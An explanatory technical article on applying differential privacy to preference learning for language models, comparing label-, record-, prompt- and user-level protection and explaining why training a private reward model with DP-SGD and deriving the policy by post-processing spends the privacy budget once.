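# Spending a differential-privacy budget once in preference learning and deriving the policy by post-processing

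## Preference learning and differential privacy in brief

Developers refine language models with preference data. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training shifts the model towards answers like the ones they picked. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single entry in a dataset can influence what an algorithm releases. It is relevant to preference learning because many prompts come from real users, who often write about private matters.

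*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a preference record. A 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area, diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years earlier, describes hand tremors and poor sleep. The engineer asks how often switching from the drug Azilect to a dopamine agonist works well for similar patients. One candidate answer discusses the switch and the risk of impulse-control problems, while the other mostly refers the patient back to the neurologist. The record consists of the prompt, the two answers and a label indicating which answer was preferred.

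The engineer gives no name, but age, job, region and an unusual diagnosis may together fit only one person. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, recall how someone identified the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymized" medical data against public voter rolls. Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, also worried that a language model might learn one user's text and repeat it later. The question is whether a model can learn from thousands of such records what people find useful, without revealing any one of them.

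### From comparisons to a policy

The usual way to learn from preference records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The first step produces the reference policy, the starting model that the language model must stay close to in later training. The other two steps are the two stages of RLHF proper. RLHF became well known through ChatGPT, and Lambert now treats it as one part of a larger "post-training" process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct.

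A reward model is a function r(x, a) that scores an answer a to a prompt x. Nobody observes these scores. People only report which of two answers they like better, so the first stage needs a link between scores and choices, and the standard link is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(a₁ preferred to a₂ | x) = σ( r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If the two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

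Training picks the reward model under which the recorded choices are most probable. Write aʷ for the winning answer in a record and aˡ for the losing one. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood, a sum over all n records:

Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, aᵢʷ) − r(xᵢ, aᵢˡ) ).

Developers often take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small "head" that produces one number. If the head is linear and is the only part trained, training reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

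Comparisons carry no information about absolute quality. In a running example from Liu and colleagues, somebody asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the person prefers the second answer. A reward model can learn from this record that the second answer beats the first, but not whether either is good, because adding the same constant to both scores does not change the likelihood. This does not harm the policy, since adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

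The second stage uses the scores to improve the policy, meaning the rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt its probability. Simply maximising reward is risky, since the reward model is imperfect and a policy far from the reference can exploit its errors. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for its distance from the reference policy π₀. Cho and Sun write this KL-regularised value as

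V(π; r) = E[ r(x, a) ] − (1/η) · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ],

where the expectations run over prompts and, in the first term, over answers drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The parameter η > 0 sets the exchange rate. A small η makes distance expensive and keeps the policy close to the reference; a large η lets the reward dominate. (Other papers write β or τ for 1/η.)

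This objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, define

πᵣ(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp( η r(x, a) ) / Z(x),

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A line of algebra turns the value of any policy π at that prompt into (1/η) · log Z(x) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ πᵣ). Only the second term depends on π, and it is at its best, zero, when π equals πᵣ. So the best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(η r(x, a)) and then rescaled.

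Suppose the reference policy gives the detailed Parkinson's answer a probability of 20% and the cautious one 80%, and the reward model scores the detailed answer 1 point higher. The new policy gives the detailed answer a probability of 22% at η = 0.1, 40% at η = 1, and 97% at η = 5.

This is easy to calculate when there are only two answers. For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible string of text, which no computer can evaluate. Developers therefore approximate the solution, commonly with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

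*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which solves the closed form for the reward. The reward equals (1/η) · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss can then be written in terms of the policy alone, so DPO trains the policy directly on the preference records, without a separate reward model.

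### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy compares two runs of an algorithm, one on a dataset D and one on a neighbouring dataset D′ that differs from D in one protected unit, here a whole preference record. Depending on the convention, "differs" means that somebody replaced the record, or that somebody added or removed it. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

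Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ.

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget. When both are near zero, the two runs produce almost the same distribution of outputs, so an observer can't reliably tell from an output which dataset was used.

Ted's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* uses an old survey technique to show where ε comes from. A survey asks people whether they used illegal drugs last week, and each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Drug users then answer "yes" 75% of the time, and non-users 25%. The ratio is 3, so the survey is differentially private with e^ε = 3, or ε ≈ 1.1, and δ = 0. Any single "yes" is deniable, but with a thousand respondents the analyst can subtract the expected random answers and estimate the true rate quite well. Private training of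 a reward model relies on the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy, with the noise added during training.

For a dataset of n records, δ should be smaller than 1/n, so δ = 10⁻⁵ is too large for 100,000 records. An algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, because replacing one record shifts the distribution of its output by at most 1/n. Yet it exposes somebody on every run. For this reason, Dwork and Roth call values of δ around 1/n very dangerous.

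Cho and Sun describe (ε, δ) as an ε-guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* that this common shorthand is wrong as stated, because an algorithm can satisfy the (ε, δ) definition and still exceed the ε-limit with probability above δ. The correction is small when δ is tiny. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, their conversion formula gives a limit of about 1.0001, valid with probability at least 99%.

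Differential privacy also does not hide facts about people in general. In Dwork and Roth's example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurer may then raise the premium, but it would have done so whether or not that smoker took part. Likewise, a model may learn from many records that dopamine agonists carry a risk of impulse-control problems, and apply this to the engineer, without breaching the guarantee.

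### Reading ε as a change in belief

Most people, including many who have to choose ε, have little sense of what a value such as ε = 2 means. Kazan and colleagues translate it into what an observer could learn. They assume the best-informed observer possible, who knows every other record in the dataset and the contents of the engineer's record, and is unsure only whether the dataset includes it.

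The observer starts with some probability p that it does, then sees the output. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of two probabilities, that of the output with the record present and that of the same output with the record absent. When δ = 0, differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε. The observer's new probability is therefore at most

p / ( p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε) ),

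and if the observer began at even odds this becomes e^ε / (1 + e^ε). It is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, with ε in place of the reward gap.

| ε | Ceiling from a prior of 50% | From 10% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

Researchers do use ε = 8, the value in the last row. Wu and colleagues include it among their settings, and Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) make it their main one in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*. At that level, the definition alone could let a worst-case observer go from a faint suspicion to near certainty. The percentages are upper limits, however. Real observers know far less than the worst-case observer, and a particular algorithm may never reach the limit. Only experiments can determine how close real attacks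 come to it.

The table assumes δ = 0 and neighbours that differ by adding or removing a record. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, derived limits on the change in belief when neighbours differ by replacing a record and δ is above zero. These limits can fail with some small probability, but in simulations with Gaussian noise they failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theoretical maximum.

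### Using the same records more than once

Under sequential composition, privacy losses add. If two algorithms that are (ε₁, δ₁)- and (ε₂, δ₂)-differentially private read the same records, the pair is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private, even when the second algorithm also sees the first one's output. Training a reward model with budget (1, 10⁻⁶) and then a policy on the same records with another (1, 10⁻⁶) therefore gives a total of (2, 2 × 10⁻⁶). Leaving δ aside, the observer who began at even odds can now become at most 88% certain, compared with 73% after one stage alone.

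Simple addition overstates the privacy loss when there are many steps. Kazan and colleagues consider a series of releases from one dataset, each with ε = 0.05, and calculate when the ceiling for an observer who starts at even odds passes 80%. This happens after 28 releases under simple addition and after 96 under the tightest known rule, where the ceiling holds with 95% probability. The loss still grows with more releases under the tighter rule.

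If the algorithms read separate records, parallel composition applies and the total budget is the largest of the individual budgets. For example, running one algorithm at ε = 1 on each of three separate sets of 10,000 records still gives ε = 1 overall, because each record affects only one of the algorithms. Wu and colleagues built their pipeline this way, with separate data for instruction tuning, the reward model and PPO. They had to assume that each user contributes to only one of the sets. If the same person could appear in all three, the budgets would add up to ε = 3 by the simple rule, and the ceiling on an attacker's confidence, starting from even odds, would rise to 95%.

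A pipeline that privatises both the reward model and the policy must therefore split either the records or the privacy budget between the two stages. RLHF can avoid this split because the records affect the policy only through the reward model. DPO has no such intermediate step, and neither does training on verifiable rewards when the prompts are confidential. In the latter case, as Zhao and colleagues observe, the policy processes the private prompts throughout training, so the noise has to be added to the policy update itself.

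Cho and Sun's design spends the whole budget once, on training a reward model on all the preference records with a differentially private algorithm such as DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise. It then derives the policy from this private reward model and a reference policy that does not depend on the records. It uses the closed form where Z(x) is computable and otherwise uses best-of-N, which draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. This second step is post-processing because it does not use the records again, so the policy and every answer it gives carry the same (ε, δ) guarantee as the reward model.

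## What is protected when the whole record is private

An (ε, δ) guarantee compares an algorithm's behaviour on two neighbouring datasets, so its meaning depends on how the neighbours differ. Whatever they differ in is the protected unit. NIST (2023), the US standards agency, wrote in draft guidelines that in many ways the unit matters more to real-world privacy than the value of ε. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*.

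In NIST's example, a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, and one customer buys 610 of them. An observer knows what everybody else bought. If neighbouring datasets differ in one sale, the guarantee hides whether this customer bought 610 lattes or 611. The observer may still learn whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because those totals differ by far more than one sale. If neighbouring datasets differ in all of one customer's purchases, the guarantee hides that too.

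### Four units on one record

If the engineer with Parkinson's disease preferred the detailed answer, the engineer's record is (x, a₁, a₂, 1), where x is the prompt, a₁ is the detailed answer, a₂ is the cautious one, and 1 means that the first answer was preferred. Dataset D contains this record among many others. Dataset D′ is identical to D except for the protected unit.

| Protected unit | In D | In D′ | What an observer may still learn |
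|---|---|---|---|
| Label | (x, a₁, a₂, 1) | (x, a₁, a₂, 2) | The prompt and both answers, word for word |
| Whole record | (x, a₁, a₂, 1) | (x′, a₁′, a₂′, y′), say a question about baking bread | Patterns across the engineer's other records |
| Prompt | Every record built on x | None of these records | What the engineer asked in other prompts |
| User | Every record from the engineer | None of these records | Whatever other people's records show |

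The first two rows offer very different levels of protection. An algorithm that ignores the labels and publishes every prompt and answer in full satisfies label privacy with ε = 0, because flipping a label doesn't change its output. Protecting the whole record also protects the label, at the same (ε, δ), because flipping the label is one way of replacing the record.

This holds when neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, as in Cho and Sun. If they instead differ by the addition or removal of one record, a replacement takes two steps, so ε doubles.

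Hiding the prompt alone would not be enough. In Cho and Sun's example, the detailed answer begins by addressing patients in their 30s with early-onset Parkinson's and then names Azilect. Someone who saw only that answer would learn the engineer's age range, diagnosis and medication.

Zhao and colleagues protect the prompt in DP-GRPO, their method for verifiable rewards, where the problem itself is confidential and the model keeps writing new answers to it. In preference data, removing a prompt is the same as removing a record if each prompt occurs only once. But if someone ranks four answers to one prompt, the ranking yields six pairwise records with that prompt, and a guarantee for one record is weaker than a guarantee for the prompt.

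*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) defines the user unit for preference data. Each of n users contributes m records, and neighbouring datasets differ in all m records of one user. A second version of the definition protects only that user's labels. The paper's "user" is the person who labels the data. An engineer may both write the prompt and pick the answer, but a hired annotator labels prompts that strangers wrote, so a developer who claims user-level privacy has to specify whether the user is the prompt's writer or the labeller.

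### Label privacy and randomised response

The simplest way to protect a label is randomised response, the method behind the coin-flip drug survey. It flips the label with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε) before anyone uses it, and otherwise keeps it. The flip probability is 38% at ε = 0.5, 27% at ε = 1 and 12% at ε = 2.

Under randomised response, the ratio of the two probabilities is exactly e^ε, the largest the definition allows. Suppose the noisy label on the engineer's record marks the detailed answer as preferred. An observer who began at even odds can now be 73% sure that the engineer really preferred it, which is the maximum for ε = 1.

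Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024) distinguish two settings in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*. In the local model, each person randomises the label before handing it over, so the developer never sees the true one. In the central model, the developer holds the true labels and adds noise during training. The local model requires less trust in the developer but makes the reward model harder to estimate accurately.

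Flipped labels also distort what a reward model learns. If people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, A wins only about 68% of the comparisons after randomised response at ε = 1. A reward model fitted without accounting for the flips would underestimate how strongly people prefer A. The likelihood can be modified to include the flips, but Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound for this method holds only when ε is above a threshold, where privacy is weaker.

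They therefore designed a different loss. At ε = 1, it takes 73% of the usual loss for the noisy label and subtracts 27% of the usual loss for the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel and 46% of the clean loss remains. On average, the best reward model is then the same as without noise, but the training signal is weaker.

### Who is at risk

Whether the label is the right thing to protect depends on who might be harmed. Chowdhury and colleagues focus on the annotator. They argue that developers usually take prompts from public datasets, so the annotator's opinion is the only private item in the record. Zhang and colleagues give the example of investment advisers who rate a model's recommendations and whose choices may reveal their strategies and appetite for risk. On a politically charged prompt, a preference may reveal the annotator's political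 views.

Cho and Sun reply that the person at risk may be the user who wrote the prompt. The engineer's choice between two answers is a minor detail compared with the diagnosis, age, job and region in the engineer's prompt. Label privacy assumes that the attacker already knows the text, so for this record it protects almost nothing the engineer would want to keep private.

Each side is right about its own kind of data. Label privacy suits paid annotators who compare summaries of public Reddit posts, as in a well-known OpenAI dataset, but not logs of private conversations, which Cho and Sun built their design for.

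### Label privacy built into DPO

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, adapted DPO to the case where only the label is sensitive. They call two records preference neighbours if they have the same prompt and pair of answers but opposite labels. An algorithm has ε-preference privacy if flipping one label changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, with no δ. Their attacker knows the prompt and both answers, sees the trained model and its intermediate checkpoints, and tries to learn which answer the person preferred.

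PrivDPO uses the fact that a record's label affects only one number in its DPO training step, even in a model with billions of parameters. The step moves the model by an amount proportional to ψ · v. The vector v is the direction that makes the first answer more probable relative to the second, and it does not depend on the label. The number ψ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the model currently favours the losing answer. If the label flips, v stays the same and ψ − 1 replaces ψ, which changes the number by exactly 1.

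PrivDPO adds noise only to this number. It uses

ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and

ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability 1/(1 + e^ε).

For ψ = 0.4 and ε = 1, the step uses 0.98 with probability 73% and −1.18 with probability 27%, which averages to 0.4. The opposite label would give the same two numbers with the probabilities swapped, so the ratio is again e^ε.

Developers often fine-tune the starting model on the winning answers before they run DPO, which reveals labels before the private stage begins. Jiang and colleagues also closed this easily overlooked leak by fine-tuning on both answers equally.

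PrivDPO was tested on Anthropic-HH, a public set of 161,000 dialogues with preference labels. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs for which training raised the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the other answer, relative to the reference policy.

| Method | Protected unit | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
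| Ordinary DPO | None | – | 64.8% |
| PrivDPO | Label | 1 | 63.6% |
| Randomised response, then DPO | Label | 1 | 60.3% |
| PrivDPO | Label | 0.5 | 59.4% |
| Randomised response, then DPO | Label | 0.5 | 58.6% |
| DPO trained with DP-SGD | Whole record | 16 | 55% |

At ε = 1, label privacy lowered the score by about one percentage point. At ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred PrivDPO's answers to those of ordinary DPO in 40% to 49% of comparisons on this dataset, depending on the model. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the method reached 65.2% at ε = 0.5, compared with 55.5% for randomised response. Most of these figures come from a single random seed.

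PrivDPO's advantage over randomised response in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues measures the benefit of correcting for flipped labels, and does not show that flipping labels is a poor method. They argue that flipping biases DPO, and their baseline trains on the flipped labels without correction, but the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues removes this bias. Applying that loss to DPO and dividing by 2e^ε/(1 + e^ε) − 1, which is 0.46 at ε = 1, gives a step that takes the same two values as PrivDPO's, with the same probabilities. Flipping the labels once, before training, even has an advantage, because the developer can reuse the noisy labels as often as needed, while PrivDPO draws fresh noise on every pass and its ε adds up.

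The last row of the table shows DPO with DP-SGD, which protects the whole record. Even at ε = 16, it learned almost nothing. Its test loss fell from 0.693 to 0.688, while ordinary DPO reached 0.62. It also took six times as long to train. However, this run added noise to the updates of an entire policy, in batches of 64 records, so it does not show how well a private reward model would do. The ε values for labels and for whole records are also not directly comparable.

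Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised labels. An attacker guessed the preferred answer from the model's scores, and the team measured how much training improved the guesses on training pairs beyond the improvement on test pairs. On Anthropic-HH, this extra gain was 9.8 percentage points for ordinary DPO and 0.01 for PrivDPO at ε = 0.5. Uncorrected randomised response did about as well, at 0.17. The test used one simple attack, which the team describes as a sanity check. They also state that protecting the preference alone is insufficient when prompts or answers are sensitive.

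### When one person supplies many records

Protecting whole records covers the engineer's prompt, but only one record at a time. Suppose the engineer asked ten questions over a year, about tremors, sleep, medication and telling an employer, and each was a separate record. Dwork and Roth describe a similar risk with Mr. T, who buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops. An analyst may conclude from this change that he has type 2 diabetes, although no single purchase would suggest it.

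Group privacy gives the protection that remains for all ten records together. Let D₀ be the dataset with the engineer's records, and replace them one at a time until D₁₀ contains none. Each step changes one record, so the definition applies to each step. Two steps give

Pr[ M(D₀) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D₁) ∈ S ] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[ M(D₂) ∈ S ] + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Continuing to k steps multiplies the probability by e^(kε) and adds

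δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

If each record has a privacy budget of (ε, δ) = (1, 10⁻⁵), the guarantee for an engineer with ten records weakens to ε = 10 and δ ≈ 0.13. Group privacy multiplies ε by 10 and δ by the sum 1 + e + … + e⁹, which is about 12,800.

With an ε of 10, the worst-case observer's suspicion could rise from 1% to more than 99%. The δ is a bigger problem, because an event that could never happen without the engineer's records, such as the policy printing the diagnosis, could happen with a probability of up to 13% when they are included. At thirteen records, the added δ term exceeds 1, so the inequality no longer limits any probability.

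These figures are upper limits that hold for any algorithm, and a particular one may do better. If an algorithm adds Gaussian noise once, calibrated exactly to (1, 10⁻⁵), a direct calculation for ten records gives a δ of about 0.004 at ε = 10. That is much smaller than 0.13, but still far too large for a dataset of thousands of people.

Annotators are less well protected than the engineer, because one annotator may label hundreds of records. Protecting each record separately hides any single judgement, but the annotator's judgements taken together may still reveal their political leanings.

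A developer can start from the guarantee a person should have and work backwards to the guarantee for each record. For a person's ten records to add up to ε = 1, each needs ε = 0.1, and δ must also shrink to about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per record for a total of 10⁻⁵. Under randomised response, as Zhang and colleagues point out, each of a user's m labels gets only ε/m. With ten labels and a total of ε = 1, the flip probability rises to 47.5%, so each noisy label is barely better than a coin toss. Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, averages each user's gradients and adds noise to the averages.

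Another option is to cap contributions, for example by keeping at most k records from each person. NIST recommends protecting the user by default, and notes that a cap achieves this but requires noise that grows with k. A cap that resets every month protects much less, since it doesn't cover habits or conditions that persist from month to month, such as a lifelong illness.

Cho and Sun want to protect the end user, but their unit of privacy is one record. Protecting a record is equivalent to protecting a user only if each user contributes a single record. Otherwise the developer has to cap the number of records per user, or treat all of a user's records as a single unit during training.

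### What stays exposed under every unit

Even user-level privacy does not hide general facts. A model may learn from other patients' records that people who take Azilect usually have Parkinson's disease. A colleague who notices the engineer's pill box can then work out the diagnosis, whether or not the engineer contributed a record.

Other people may also write about the engineer, so conversations do not fit Dwork and Roth's informal picture of a database, in which each row holds one individual's data. The engineer's partner might ask how to support a 35-year-old with early-onset Parkinson's, and that record would remain even if the developer deleted everything from the engineer. The partner's record is itself a protected unit, so one such record does little harm. But if relatives, doctors and colleagues all mention the diagnosis, the chaining argument applies again, with people in place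 of records. With thirteen such contributors, each protected at (1, 10⁻⁵), the definition alone no longer limits what the policy may reveal about the engineer.

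## Training the reward model under differential privacy

In Cho and Sun's design, only the training of the reward model reads the preference records, so the noise has to be added there. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues present DP-SGD, an algorithm that limits each record's influence at each training step. They explain that adding noise to the finished weights of a normally trained neural network works badly, because there is generally no tight limit on how far one record can move those weights, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

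### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training computes a gradient, the direction in which the model's error on a small batch of records grows fastest. It then moves the weights θ a small step in the opposite direction. DP-SGD does the same with a clipped and noisy gradient. Its settings are a sampling rate q, a clipping norm C and a noise multiplier s. For a dataset of n records, each step runs as follows.

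1. Put each record into the batch with probability q, independently of the others (Poisson sampling).
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each sampled record separately.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than C to length C, keeping its direction. This multiplies gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s·C to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by qn, the expected batch size.
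6. Subtract the learning rate times the result from θ, or pass the result to an optimiser such as AdamW.

After clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum in step 4 by a vector of length at most C, which is the sum's sensitivity. (Replacing a record can change the sum by 2C.) As Zhao and colleagues point out, sensitivity and noise both scale with C, so C doesn't affect the privacy budget. The number of weights doesn't affect the budget either. One record shifts the sum along a single direction, so the privacy calculation only has to compare two one-dimensional distributions. But noise is still added to every weight, which reduces accuracy.

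Each record's gradient has to be clipped before averaging, as the practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that instead clips the average gradient of the whole batch. One very large gradient could then reverse the clipped average, changing it by 2C, where C is the clipping threshold. With per-record clipping and the paper's batch size of 256, adding one record changes the average by at most C/256. Clipping the average therefore requires noise hundreds of times larger, and bigger batches do not reduce it.

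Step 5 divides by the expected batch size because the actual size depends on whether a particular record is present. The order of steps 4 and 5 also matters. Cho and Sun write the update with noise of standard deviation s·C added after averaging, which for a batch of 64 would be 64 times the noise that steps 4 and 5 produce. Their experiments used Opacus, a software library that follows the standard form above.

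### Adding up the steps

Each step adds some privacy loss, and an accounting method tracks the total over the whole run. With s = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a single step has ε ≈ 4.4 if the observer knows that the record was in the batch. Normally the observer doesn't know this. In Cho and Sun's language-model experiment, with 32,000 training records and an expected batch size of 64, a record has a 0.2% chance of entering any given batch. It enters about two of the 1,000 batches, and nobody outside learns which. With s = 1, the entire run would therefore have ε ≈ 0.8 under the type of accounting that Opacus used. In practice, Cho and Sun specified the target ε and Opacus calculated the noise.

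Better accounting can lower the stated ε without changing the training. Abadi and colleagues give an example with a sampling rate of 1%, a noise multiplier of 4 and 10,000 steps. The best earlier composition rule gives ε ≈ 9.34, and their moments accountant gives 1.26. Ignoring δ, this lowers the maximum confidence that an observer who starts at even odds can reach that a given record was in the training data from 99.99% to 78%. Such calculations are valid only if the code samples data in the way the proof assumes.

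### Why a linear reward head has bounded gradients

Cho and Sun's reward model is a linear head on a frozen language model, the backbone. The backbone turns a prompt x and an answer a into a feature vector φ(x, a), and the score is the sum of the features weighted by θ, r(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ⟩. Training changes only θ. Suppose every feature vector has norm at most L, which a normalisation step can enforce.

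For one preference record, let d = φ(x, aʷ) − φ(x, aˡ) be the difference between the features of the winning and the losing answer. The Bradley–Terry loss is

ℓ(θ) = −log σ( ⟨θ, d⟩ ).

The derivative of −log σ(t) is −(1 − σ(t)), so the chain rule gives

∇ℓ(θ) = −( 1 − σ(⟨θ, d⟩) ) · d.

The factor in brackets is the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong answer winning, so it lies between 0 and 1. By the triangle inequality, the length of d is at most ‖φ(x, aʷ)‖ + ‖φ(x, aˡ)‖ ≤ 2L. The gradient's length is therefore at most 2L for every record and every θ. With C = 2L, step 3 never changes a gradient, so the only distortion from privacy is the added noise.

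In one example record, the preferred answer has features (0.6, 0.8) and the rejected answer has features (0.8, −0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so L = 1 and C = 2. The difference d is (−0.2, 1.4). At θ = (0, 0) the model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, so the gradient is −0.5 · (−0.2, 1.4) = (0.1, −0.7). Its length is 0.71, which is less than C, so clipping doesn't change it.

With a noise multiplier of 1, step 4 adds noise with standard deviation 2 to each coordinate of the sum. Dividing by an expected batch size of 64 reduces this to 0.031. The record's contribution shrinks to (0.0016, −0.011), so the noise is about three times its larger coordinate and obscures it. If 64 records all pointed the same way, their average would have length 0.71, about 23 times the noise per coordinate, so the step preserves what many records share.

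A linear head also takes little compute and memory to train privately. According to *How to DP-fy ML*, computing a separate gradient for each record is generally the slowest part of DP-SGD. Jiang and colleagues put one such gradient at more than 100 GB for a full model with 32 billion parameters. Cho and Sun's head on Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, has 2,049 trainable parameters, consisting of a weight for each of 2,048 features and a constant. The constant cancels in every comparison, so DP-SGD updates it with noise alone, which is harmless.

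### When the clipping norm is below 2L

Cho and Sun set C = 2L in their simulations. In the language-model experiment, they set C = 1 and describe no extra normalisation of the features. Gemma's last normalisation layer scales a vector of 2,048 numbers to a length of about 45 before applying a learned rescaling. Gradients longer than 1 are therefore likely, so clipping may have been common in this experiment, although it was meant to avoid clipping.

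Clipping has milder consequences for a linear head than for a deep network. It caps the factor 1 − σ(⟨θ, d⟩) in each example's gradient at C/‖d‖. The clipped gradient is still the gradient of a convex loss, so there are no local minima that aren't global. This loss has a straight line in place of the steep part of the original curve.

Clipping can, however, distort the size of the rewards. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, which corresponds to a true reward gap of 0.85. If d has length 20 and C = 1, clipped training on many such comparisons settles at a gap of 3.8, even without noise. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so in this example it makes the same choice as it would with the true rewards. The closed-form policy at η = 1 would multiply the odds of A by 46 instead of 2.3.

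### Why DPO and PPO have no such bound

DPO applies the same logistic loss directly to the policy. Its gradient for one record is

−(1/η) · (1 − σ(z)) · ( ∇log π(aʷ|x) − ∇log π(aˡ|x) ),

where z is the reward gap implied by the policy. The difference between two score functions, ∇log π, replaces the feature difference d. Cho and Sun argue that a score function has no uniform bound because it equals ∇π/π, and π can be arbitrarily close to zero.

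That reason is incomplete, because ∇π usually shrinks along with π. For example, suppose a policy chooses from a fixed list of answers with probabilities proportional to exp(⟨φ(x, a), θ⟩). Its score function is φ(x, a) minus the average feature vector under the policy, so its length is at most 2L however unlikely the answer is. In the DPO gradient, the averages in the two answers' score functions cancel and leave d, so the gradient's length is at most 2L/η.

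Cho and Sun's conclusion still holds for real language models, because answers are long and networks are deep. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so its gradient is also a sum over tokens, and a 300-token answer can produce a far larger gradient than a one-word answer. For weights deep in the network, the gradient also passes through all the later layers, whose weights can grow during training. No fixed number bounds the gradient's size for every record and every setting of the weights, so only clipping can provide the limit that DP-SGD needs.

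This clipping can bias the update. For example, if a model has a single weight and ten records, one with gradient +10 and nine with gradient −1, the true average gradient is +0.1. Clipping at C = 1 changes the average to −0.8, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. More data averages out the noise but does not remove this bias. Raising C to 10 would remove the bias but make the noise ten times larger.

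PPO also has a clipping rule, which discourages large changes to the policy but does not limit how much one record contributes to a step. PPO computes the ratio ρ between an answer's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and multiplies it by an advantage A, which is positive if the answer did better than expected. With the common clipping setting of 0.2, the objective stops increasing once ρ rises above 1.2 for a good answer or falls below 0.8 for a bad one.

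At the start of an update the two policies are identical, so ρ = 1 and the ratio rule is inactive. The gradient of ρA is then A · ∇log π(a|x), which still includes the score function. Zhao and colleagues take only one step per batch of answers, so the rule never acts in their training. It also fails to act when a bad answer has become more likely. In that case the gradient is A · ρ · ∇log π(a|x), which grows with ρ. Private PPO therefore also needs the per-record gradient clipping of DP-SGD.

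### The reward objective or the small head?

Cho and Sun compare a linear reward head with policies they train using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. The two approaches differ in both objective and model. The LoRA policies have 102,400 trainable parameters while the head has 2,049, and Cho and Sun caution against reading the result as a comparison at equal size.

The policy with a fixed list of answers separates the two factors, because DPO and reward learning then have the same features, the same number of weights and, apart from the factor 1/η, the same form of gradient. The reward objective therefore does not by itself prevent clipping. A reward model also loses the 2L bound once training extends to the backbone. *PrivMedChat* (2026), a system for medical dialogue, trains its private reward model with LoRA, so it depends on clipping just as a private policy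 does.

The reward objective makes a very small head useful. A reward model needs only one score per answer, and best-of-N can use those scores to select better answers. A language model's output layer needs a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so this layer alone has more than 500 million weights in Gemma-2B. Training a reward model is therefore a natural way to improve a policy with only 2,049 trained parameters, while DPO has no obvious equivalent.

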